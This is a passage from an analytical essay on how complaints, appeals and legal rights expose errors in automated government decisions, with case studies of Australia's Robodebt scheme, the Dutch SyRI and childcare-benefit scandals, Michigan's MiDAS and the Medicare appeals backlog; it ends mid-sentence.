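Completed online complaints rose by about 40%, or by 28% assuming a straight-line underlying trend. Complaints by telephone and to other bodies did not change significantly, and the number of people visiting the site did not rise. The increase came from people who would previously have started a complaint and given up.

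The easier form did not close the gap between groups. Complaints rose slightly less among Latino consumers than among white and Black consumers, and rose most among people over 70. Grosz and Raval take this as support for Raval's view that the gap reflects social alienation, a feeling of being cut off from institutions, more than a lack of information. A shorter form does little to encourage people who think nobody will read their complaint.

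The additional complaints also tended to be about milder problems. The share of desktop complaints that reported a loss of money fell by 2.6 percentage points. This fits Prendergast's argument about the effort of complaining, since people with more at stake were already willing to struggle through the old form. But the new complaints were also shorter and used simpler language, so the old form may have deterred less confident writers as well as people with trivial problems.

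Administrative burden is political scientists' term for the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with an agency. The burden is heavier for someone who works two jobs, reads the agency's language poorly or cannot afford advice. Fear adds to it, since a claimant may worry that the official she criticises will handle her next application, and an immigrant may worry about the right to stay. In a December 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of harming a future application for a green card. People who are afraid to claim a benefit are also unlikely to complain about a mistake, though the survey did not cover complaints.

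Researchers rarely have a list of victims like Raval's. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) measures under-reporting without one, using reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. Officials don't know when a tree fell, so they cannot directly measure how long residents took to report it. But after the first report they know the tree is down, and they can use later reports of the same tree to estimate how quickly residents report fallen trees. If extra reports arrive every five days in one district and every 20 days in another, and residents report at a steady rate, the first reports also took about five and 20 days on average. Liu and colleagues found large differences between neighbourhoods, related to residents' social and economic circumstances.

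The method works because many people walk past the same tree, whereas a wrong fine usually has only one witness. Two drivers fined because of the same faulty camera might count as witnesses to one problem, but only if somebody recognises that their complaints have the same cause.

### People who cannot know

Some automated decisions harm people who don't know the decision was made. Suppose an agency's software scores a million benefit claimants for risk of fraud and sends the 10,000 with the highest scores to investigators, who clear 9,000 of them. The people cleared may have spent days finding bank statements while their payments were stopped. But the final decision about them is correct, so they have nothing to appeal, and they may never learn that a score selected them. If the software gives single mothers unfairly high scores, each mother investigated sees only her own case and can't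 tell from it that there is a pattern.

In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined records from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law did not require officials to tell people individually that the system had flagged them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because neither the public nor the people affected could check how the system worked.

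The same problem can affect applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, warns that biased risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can effectively shut some groups out of public services. It allows organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect this bias. Such data makes it easier to find a pattern that no single applicant could see, but the regulation does not require anyone to look for one.

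### Rights to notice and explanation

Lawmakers can help more people notice and report wrong decisions by making agencies tell them what they have decided and why. Notice helps a person recognise that a decision has affected her, and reasons help her judge whether it was a mistake. A patient who is told only that a treatment is "not medically necessary" has little to check. If she is told that her file contains no record of earlier physiotherapy, she can send the record. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers covered by the new federal rule have had to give specific reasons for refusing prior authorization.

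Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, contains the main European right concerning automated decisions. Since May 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions where a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents or another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A public agency will usually rely on another law, which must contain its own safeguards.

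The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an agency might avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to lend to someone. In February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract, the court ruled that organisations must explain in understandable terms how they used a person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

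The AI Act adds two rights. Under one of them, Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*), any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a remedy. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and an agency can make a wrong decision about somebody without breaching it.

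Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision about her and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems in most categories of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*.

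The 2026 amendments changed the timetable around these rights:

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts solely automated decisions | May 2018, not changed by the amendments |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Allows complaints to a supervisor | 2 August 2026, not changed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Gives a right to an explanation on request | 2 August 2026, not changed |
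| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Requires users of Annex III systems to tell people that the system helps decide about them | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |

The amending regulation postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not mention the start date of Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so people can formally already ask for an explanation under that article.

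The Article 86 right may have almost no effect for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would exempt a benefits agency's existing system from Article 86 for up to four years. A claimant could reply that Annex III already exists and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The European Union's amending regulation does not settle which reading is correct.

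The delay to Article 26(11), which requires notice that an AI system is being used, may matter more. A person has to ask for an explanation under Article 86, and she has little reason to ask if nobody has told her that an AI system was involved. The people in the SyRI case would have needed that notice before asking for an explanation.

The Act also does not cover all automated decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so a program that wrongly refuses every 65-year-old, or a scheme like Robodebt that averages incomes by formula, might not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit.

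People complaining under Article 85 also need to know which authority supervises the system. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is an online form in all the EU's official languages, but it accepts complaints only about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Someone with a complaint about a city's welfare software would normally have to go to a national authority. Complainants must also give their name and contact details. The Commission's separate anonymous channel is open only to people with a professional connection to an AI company or an organisation that uses its systems.

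### People who complain for others

Many of these obstacles are smaller for an organisation that handles such cases regularly. A legal-aid lawyer already knows the rules, does not depend on the agency for her rent and may see the same mistake in several clients' letters. She also has a reputation to protect, and Bawn thought that such a concern gives organised groups a reason to be truthful.

In 2016, for example, Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive, which nurses had previously judged themselves. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from a series of clients whose hours had fallen sharply although their health had not improved. The clients could feel the loss of several hours of care a week, but they had no way to find an error in the code, and the nurses could not explain the results.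 The lawyers sued, and during the case they discovered that the software mishandled cerebral palsy.

Unions and advocacy groups can go to court on behalf of people who do not know anything has happened to them. Civil-rights organisations brought the SyRI case, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions in the EU over breaches of the AI Act (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This will probably help customers of banks and insurers more than benefit claimants, because the law on collective actions covers how businesses treat consumers.

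Reporters can examine a system as a whole. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. They had obtained the model, so they could change one characteristic of an imaginary person and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. Thousands of individual complaints would not have revealed this, because no recipient could compare her score with anyone else's.

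Such investigations need time, money and an agency that releases its records. Alarms are therefore likely to work best where there are many watchers, and in the United States watchers are concentrated in Washington. *Further from the People?* (Seifter 2018) compares how groups and media outside government oversee federal and state agencies. State agencies are generally less open, fewer watchdog groups follow them, and a shrinking number of journalists cover them. State groups that represent the public are weaker than both state business lobbies and their own federal counterparts.

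Seifter links weak outside oversight of state agencies to failures that almost nobody wanted. Agencies left people in Flint, Michigan, with unsafe drinking water, failed to inspect gas pipelines and let subsidised housing fall below legal standards. More oversight might not have prevented these failures, since the states may also have lacked money or competent staff. Seifter acknowledges that states differ widely, that existing watchdogs have sometimes forced corrections and that too much outside pressure can paralyse an agency. But her argument contradicts the common belief that state government is easier to watch because it is closer to the people.

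The weakness matters for automated decisions because states run many of the programmes that use them, including Medicaid and unemployment insurance. A national group, the National Employment Law Project, used figures from the federal audit to draw attention to Georgia's wrong denials.

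## Whether anyone adds the complaints together

Legal Aid of Arkansas traced its clients' lost home care to a software fault partly because several people with the same problem had come to the same office. If each had gone to a different lawyer, each lawyer would have seen one client with fewer hours of care and an official explanation that might have been right. A complaint about one decision is little evidence about a system's other decisions, so somebody has to notice that many complaints share a cause.

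Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that her agency's method of calculating debts is faulty. If the method is sound, people who appeal win 30% of the time because of mistakes in individual cases. If it is faulty, they win 80% of the time. Seeing the agency lose one appeal should raise her estimate only to about 2.6%. If she sees 20 appeals and the agency loses 16, she should be more than 99% sure that the method is faulty. But if ten officials handle two of those appeals each, none of them has reason to put the chance above 7%.

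A written ruling can make it unnecessary to add complaints together. When a judge explains that an agency's method breaks the law, her reasons apply to everyone the agency used it on, provided that other people read them. The Australian government lost hundreds of appeals over its Robodebt scheme, and there were rulings that explained the fault, but the scheme still ran for years.

### How Robodebt produced debts

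Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what a person earned in those two weeks. The Department of Human Services made the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. For years, Human Services had compared the earnings people reported with annual tax records. Its staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and asked employers for details when they could not settle a case.

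A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme that replaced these checks. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the new process:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had told Human Services.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent her a letter telling her to explain the difference online.
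3. If she did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often a whole year.
4. If her average income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department demanded the difference, with a 10% penalty.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The software averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that basis she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight while she was claiming. The software therefore calculates an overpayment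 of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for $5,850 plus a penalty of $585, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also overpay people, few of whom would report the mistake. Under the same rules, someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $1,000 in the next is entitled to $550 for the two, but averaging would give her $600.

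People needed payslips from as long as five years earlier to disprove a false debt, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some former claimants had moved and never saw the letter. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. The government planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three tax years alone and expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

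### Warnings before and after the launch

The first warnings came from inside the government. Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That December, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change, but the proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that a senior Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled Social Services by denying that the plan involved averaging.

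The full online system started in September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 letters a week. Staff had previously investigated that many cases in a year. By late January 2017, Human Services had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people.

People outside the government raised the alarm within about three months. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts, some of which people first heard about from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister in December 2016 and explained why averaging gave wrong answers. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, took his constituents' cases to ministers and the Ombudsman. McCubbins and Schwartz's theory of oversight relies on people and groups like these. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not really changed. The government later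 refunded about 381,000 people, so most of them probably received their demands after these warnings.

### The rulings that nobody published

Anyone with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned or rejected averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). (The minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the first figure as 424.) The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 880 people who later received a refund.

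The most important ruling came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member. Before deciding, Carney required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that an average could not prove a debt. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The commission found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law.

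The department could have challenged Carney's ruling in the tribunal's second tier, but that tier usually published its decisions. The department accepted defeat, which kept the ruling private. It corrected the debt in each case it lost and went on using averages for everyone else. Its lawyers had found no legal error to appeal against, but the prospect of publicity also influenced them. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 one of them advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

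Other applicants could not cite rulings they had never seen, and the department did not tell the tribunal about those rulings in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. One tribunal member could therefore reject averaging while another, unaware of the earlier reasoning, accepted it. The department then used the disagreement to justify continuing to use averaging.

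Human Services was the only party to all these cases, so it was well placed to count them, but neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal rulings and spotting patterns. The official who ran the internal reviews that preceded tribunal appeals admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). Social security law already required the head of Social Services to pay due regard to relevant rulings, but this duty had no effect because nobody had told the head about the rulings against averaging.

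### The Ombudsman and the draft advice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could act without waiting for an appeal. The office opened an inquiry into the whole scheme in January 2017 and asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services first supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no law. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed its plans to address the lawyers' concerns.

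The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the software's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited this report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. The inquiry therefore did more harm than no inquiry would have done, because it gave the government an independent endorsement.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It said it lacked admissible evidence to prove a crime against Wilson or Withnell. It cleared the four other people referred by the Royal Commission, including the former minister Scott Morrison. But deception does not fully explain the Ombudsman's mistake, because the Royal Commission thought the officials' explanation made no sense even on its face.

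In 2018 Carney, no longer a tribunal member, published an article criticising the scheme. The article and another adverse ruling worried officials at Social Services, who asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. That August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and averaging continued for another 15 months. The commission concluded that the official responsible had not told the minister or the department's head about it.

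The Ombudsman returned to the question of legality in a draft report in early 2019. The head of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that the passage might influence a pending court case. The Ombudsman removed the passage on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not prove the debt in that case, but nobody at the department told the Ombudsman.

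### Two court cases and a group claim

In the pending case, Madeleine Masterton had asked the Federal Court in February 2019 to review her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But a second claimant, Deanna Amato, filed her own case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, confirmed that averages alone could not prove a debt. The agency waited five weeks before telling its minister.

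The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Soon afterwards it agreed to a Federal Court declaration in Amato's favour. Unlike the tribunal's first tier, the court sat in public and made orders the department could not ignore. But the outcome still depended on someone being willing to sue after the department had tried to end the first case with a financial concession.

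A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together, so it pools complaints without the agency's help. The Robodebt class action began on the day the government announced the change, too late to stop the scheme, but it helped people recover their money. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose on part of the claim, and the government then promised refunds. The refunds came to $746 million, or just under $2,000 a person, which is too little for most people to hire their own lawyer. The government also wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

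A court approved another Robodebt settlement in June 2026, bringing the scheme's cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

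### The Netherlands and Michigan

Two similar scandals help show which parts of this story were specific to Australia. In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and used software to select some applications for closer checks. Officials often reclaimed the entire allowance because of small gaps in the paperwork. A parent who had received €8,000 but could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell deep into debt.

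From October 2013, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. The system sometimes spread earnings evenly over several weeks, as Robodebt did, and could treat a failure to answer its questions as evidence of guilt. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. When the state later re-examined about 22,000 fully automated findings of fraud, it reversed 93% of them.

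| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rang first, outside government | Recipients, charities and reporters | Parents and a lawyer acting for them | Claimants and legal clinics |
| Who could have counted | The two departments and the tribunal | The tax authority and the highest administrative court | The unemployment agency and its appeal judges |
| How long it took | Three years from the full launch | About five years from the best-known mass case, in 2014 | Less than two years |
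| What stopped it | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | Reporters, two members of parliament and a change in the court's rulings | A federal lawsuit and outside pressure |

Michigan stopped soonest. A trade union and a non-profit law centre helped claimants sue in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automated findings of fraud within months. The organisations could present the errors as the result of one faulty system rather than as individual bad luck. Three cases cannot prove that this is why Michigan stopped soonest, especially as the agency also faced political pressure.

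The Dutch case shows that somebody can add the complaints together correctly and still change little. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families unfairly in a single investigation, and recommended compensation. A lawyer inside the authority had given similar advice that March, but the authority acted on neither recommendation until the scandal grew.

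Publishing the rulings would not have been enough either. In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for these appeals, heard many parents' cases and published its decisions, but it made the error itself. It held for years that the law required full repayment, and changed its reading in October 2019. Australia's tribunal members, by contrast, had often identified the error, but few people could read their rulings.

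### Repairs since the Royal Commission

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) includes five on tribunal rulings, which ask the departments to identify significant cases and the tribunal to publish them. Since October 2024, a new body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, has replaced the old one. Justice Emilius Kyrou, who led the old tribunal through the change, described five safeguards in the bill that created it:

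- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases, and summarise this work in an annual report to Parliament.
- A senior panel can decide important cases, and other members must usually consider its rulings in similar ones.
- A revived Administrative Review Council, which an earlier government had stopped funding in 2015, can investigate patterns of bad decisions.
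- The tribunal can force an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish a decision if the president thinks it involves a significant point of law or has significant implications for policy.

Kyrou was confident that together these measures would have prevented another Robodebt. He acknowledged that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by settling the case, as Human Services had tried to do with Masterton, but said the president could alert ministers and the Council anyway.

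Parliament changed the bill after he spoke. It kept two tiers for welfare cases, and people with such cases have only restricted access to the senior panel. The department still does not usually take part in the first tier. In 2025, the Administrative Review Council asked the public in its *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* whether all three arrangements should continue.

Agencies also need to learn from the cases they lose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that account for most of the tribunal's work and found that none had a public plan for doing so. It recommended, without legal force, that agencies publish a commitment to learn from rulings and report trends to their senior executives every three months.

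In August 2024, the new tribunal's predecessor issued a ruling that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by another method of spreading people's earnings across fortnights. In October, within weeks of the new tribunal's opening, the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law. It had behaved similarly during Robodebt, but this time it publicly disagreed with a published ruling, so claimants and their lawyers could see the dispute and decide whether to take it to court.

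In 2025 the Ombudsman found another automated error, involving software that helped enforce the conditions for unemployment payments, such as attending appointments. In 2022 Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, which meant considering the person's circumstances first, but the automated process did not change. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the government cancelled 964 people's payments without properly exercising this discretion, and it kept doing so for months after officials learned of the problem.

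These cancellations came to about 35 a month nationwide, too few for most caseworkers or tribunal members to notice a pattern. Each person knew her money had stopped, but if she had also missed an appointment, she might have thought the decision was correct. Somebody had to compare the software with the new law, and individual complaints were unlikely to prompt that, however many there were.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by February 2026 the government had carried out the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on co-operating with the Ombudsman. The royal commission had also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed that work as still under way in November 2024.

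### Whether the alarm or the listener failed

Defenders of fire-alarm oversight can say that the alarm worked in Australia but the people who heard it failed to act. Recipients and charities identified the problem within months, and Carney explained the legal error soon after. Direct checks did no better. Human Services' own comparison in 2014 showed that averaging was unreliable, and the Ombudsman's inquiry endorsed the scheme. An audit sample would have measured the error rate, but its results would have gone to the same departments.

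This is a good defence of complaints as a source of information, but a weaker one of fire-alarm oversight, which also depends on somebody responding. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind credit-seeking members of the US Congress, who do not run the agencies and may belong to a different party from the president. In Australia, ministers ran the departments and usually commanded a majority in the lower house of parliament. The Senate committee could criticise the scheme but could not end it alone.

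Reporters knew that many people disputed their debts, but not that the tribunal was repeatedly rejecting the method behind them. If they had known in 2017, ministers would have found it much harder to dismiss the complaints as isolated mistakes. Secrecy and indifference reinforced each other, because the departments that did not want to act also controlled what others could learn.

### When the listener gains from the error

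Most models of complaints assume, as Prendergast's does, that the overseer wants to correct mistakes. But if each correction reduces the savings she has promised, she may prefer not to investigate, even when she knows every complaint is valid.

Suppose an agency wrongly demands $2,000 from each of 100,000 people. If 1% of them appeal, the agency cancels 1,000 debts, spends $500 on each appeal and still keeps about $197.5 million, assuming everyone else pays. If 10% appeal, it keeps $175 million. The appeals even help the agency protect its method, because it can see who is most likely to take it to court and settle with them first.

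Refunds alone do not make this unprofitable. If there is an even chance that a court will eventually order the agency to repay everyone, the agency can still expect to keep nearly $100 million in the 1% case. Losing in court would have to cost it almost $200 million on top of the refunds to wipe out that expected gain. Robodebt eventually cost more than the government had hoped to save, but most of the bill came years later, when other ministers were in office.

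This can happen even when the people in charge are honest. The judge who approved the first class-action settlement thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission quoted him with approval. An official under pressure to find savings may never ask why the agency keeps losing appeals. In that case, making it easier to complain will produce more individual refunds without changing the method.

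A court, a newspaper or an opposition politician has less to lose from discovering the pattern, but needs to see all the cases, including those the agency settles. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies were particularly poor at learning from settled cases and recommended counting them in the quarterly reports. But those reports would go to each agency's own executives, who may be the people with the savings target. The tribunal president's annual report goes to Parliament, where members of other parties can read it.

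## Whether appeal bodies can keep up with mass decisions

A tribunal can find a pattern only in cases it has decided. Australian tribunal members did at least rule on Robodebt, though the departments ignored them. If the number of decisions an agency makes grows faster than the number of people who hear appeals, someone with a valid complaint may wait years for a ruling.

### Why backlogs grow

The agency in the earlier example made ten million decisions and received about 5,000 complaints about wrong ones and 9,800 about correct ones. If a reviewer can settle 1,000 complaints a year, the agency needs 15 reviewers. Suppose new software lets it make a billion decisions a year. If the error and complaint rates stay the same, complaints grow a hundredfold, to 1.48 million, and the agency, which may have bought the software to avoid hiring people, needs 1,480 reviewers.

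Greater accuracy has a limited effect because people also complain about correct decisions. If the new software makes mistakes a hundredth as often, the number of wrong decisions stays at 200,000 and the number of valid complaints stays at 5,000. But one in a thousand people with correct decisions still complains, and that is now almost a million people. The agency still needs about 1,000 reviewers, and the share of complaints that are valid falls from a third to half a per cent.

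A backlog grows whenever more appeals arrive than the appeal body decides. If it receives 11,000 a year and decides 10,000, then after ten years 10,000 are waiting and a new appellant can expect to wait about a year. Cutting arrivals to 10,000 would stop the backlog growing, but the wait would stay at about a year until the body decided more appeals than it received. Some people will give up during a long wait, but they may be those who most need the money rather than those with the weakest cases.

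### Medicare's auditors and the hospitals

Traditional Medicare is an example of fire-alarm oversight in which the parties who raise the alarm are well organised. GAO's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016) reports that the programme processed 1.2 billion claims for payment in the fiscal year ending September 2014 and refused 128 million. Hospitals and other providers can appeal through four levels inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before going to court. At the third level, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and by law must generally decide within 90 days.

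The judges mostly met this deadline until Congress required HHS to hire private auditors across the country and pay them according to the overpayments they collected. In *American Hospital Association, et al v. Sylvia Burwell*, the appeals judge Tatel (2016) describes an agency with two conflicting duties, since Congress had ordered both the audits and the deadlines. The auditors identified $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013 alone. Many were for short hospital stays, where the auditors decided the hospital could have treated the patient without admitting her.

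Hospitals had the money, records and staff to object. In a 2014 survey by the American Hospital Association, they reported appealing 52% of the auditors' refusals and winning 66% of the appeals that had finished. The hospitals that replied may not have been typical, and the government said that only 7% of the overpayments auditors identified in 2012 had been overturned on appeal. Even so, hospitals probably challenged a far larger share of decisions than people with a wrong fine or a small benefit debt do. Appeals to judges over auditors' refusals of hospital and other inpatient claims rose from 140 in 2010 to 216,271 in 2014.

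In the table below, the figures for new appeals up to 2015 come from GAO and the average times come from HHS. The numbers of appeals waiting come mainly from the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals' *Fiscal Year (FY) 2019 Congressional Justification*, HFMA's *Is the Medicare Appeals Backlog Finally Breaking?* (2021) and notices such as the American Hospital Association's *HHS still ahead of schedule to reduce appeals backlog* (2020).

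| Fiscal year | New appeals to judges | Appeals waiting | Average days to close an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 41,733 | – | 110 |
| 2011 | 57,823 | – | 121 |
| 2012 | 127,240 | – | 135 |
| 2013 | 369,668 | – | 221 |
| 2014 | 432,534 | over 800,000 (July) | 415 |
| 2015 | 235,543 | about 900,000 | 662 |
| 2016 | – | – | 877 |
| 2017 | – | about 530,000 | 1,109 |
| 2018 | – | 417,198 | 1,194 |
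| 2019 | – | 292,517 | 1,372 |
| 2020 | – | – | 1,430 |
| 2021 | – | 60,062 | 1,260 |
| 2022 | – | 19,802 (reported in September) | 725 |
| 2023 | 20,885 (first half) | 663 older than 90 days (March) | 137 |
| 2024–2026 | – | – | 69–74 |

New appeals to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals rose tenfold between 2010 and 2014, while its budget rose by 16%. Each judge's team doubled its output to about 1,000 appeals a year, and the office warned that going faster would leave too little time for reasoned decisions. The office could decide about 72,000 appeals a year, so the 800,000 waiting in July 2014 amounted to 11 years of work. It had already stopped assigning most new appeals to judges. In 2014, 96% of the judges' decisions were late. A hospital could take a delayed case to the fourth level of appeal, but 91% of decisions there were late too.

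The average time kept rising until 2020, although the backlog had been shrinking since about 2016, because the average covers only closed appeals and the judges were closing more of the very old ones. An overseer who watched only this figure would have thought the problem was still getting worse.

### How Medicare cleared the backlog

The government's first big step was to offer hospitals a settlement from August to October 2014. Hospitals that withdrew all their eligible appeals would get 68% of the amount payable on their refused short-stay claims. By June 2015 the government had paid them about $1.3 billion. GAO estimates that the settlement resolved 243,000 of the 787,000 appeals waiting for a judge, although the office was still removing them from its records in early 2016.

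The offer was attractive to many hospitals. Judges were fully reversing 54% of the refusals they ruled on, and a hospital that kept appealing might wait years for its money. But nobody found out which of the settled refusals had been wrong. The hearings office also feared that paying to settle appeals without examining them would encourage weak ones, and that the backlog would return if new appeals still came in faster than it could decide them.

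The American Hospital Association and three hospital organisations sued HHS in May 2014. The trial judge, James Boasberg, first declined to intervene. In February 2016 the appeals court ruled that the 90-day limit was mandatory and told him to reconsider. That December he ordered HHS to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. In 2017 the appeals court, citing Kant's principle that "ought implies can", overturned the order because Boasberg had not determined whether HHS could lawfully obey it.

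More money allowed HHS to reduce the backlog. In March 2018 Congress gave HHS $182.3 million for this purpose, and HHS forecast that it could clear the backlog by 2022. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) turned this forecast into an order to cut the backlog by 19% in the first year, 49% by the second and 75% by the third, and to eliminate it in the fourth. Judge Boasberg refused to tell HHS how to do it. HHS missed the final deadline, but by March 2023 only 663 appeals were older than 90 days, according to the American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023).

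Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* gives much of the credit to the new money, which was expected to raise capacity from about 85,000 appeals a year to 188,000 (Becker's Hospital Review, *AHA, HHS present court arguments on Medicare appeals backlog*). But the fall in new appeals mattered at least as much, because it kept new cases from replacing the old ones. The office received 20,885 appeals in the first half of 2023, or about 42,000 a year, which is a tenth of the 2014 peak and fewer than it could have decided before it got the money. The money made it possible to clear the old appeals quickly. At its old capacity, and with new appeals arriving at the 2023 rate, the office would have needed about 10 years to clear the 426,594 appeals that HHS had expected to be waiting in 2018.

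New appeals fell largely because the government restrained the auditors. It clarified when Medicare would pay for a short stay and barred auditors from reviewing most stays that began between October 2013 and the end of 2015. It also cut the look-back period for certain reviews from three years to six months. The American Hospital Association (2019) noted that auditors' refusals led to only 97 new appeals in one quarter of 2019.

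This is a success of a kind for fire alarms, because hospitals complained and the government changed the practice. But it took years, and the hospitals could afford lawyers and lobbyists. Restraining the auditors presumably also let some hospitals keep Medicare payments they should not have received, which no hospital would have complained about.

### Appeals against online platforms

The largest measured system of automated enforcement with a right of appeal belongs to private companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out three stages:

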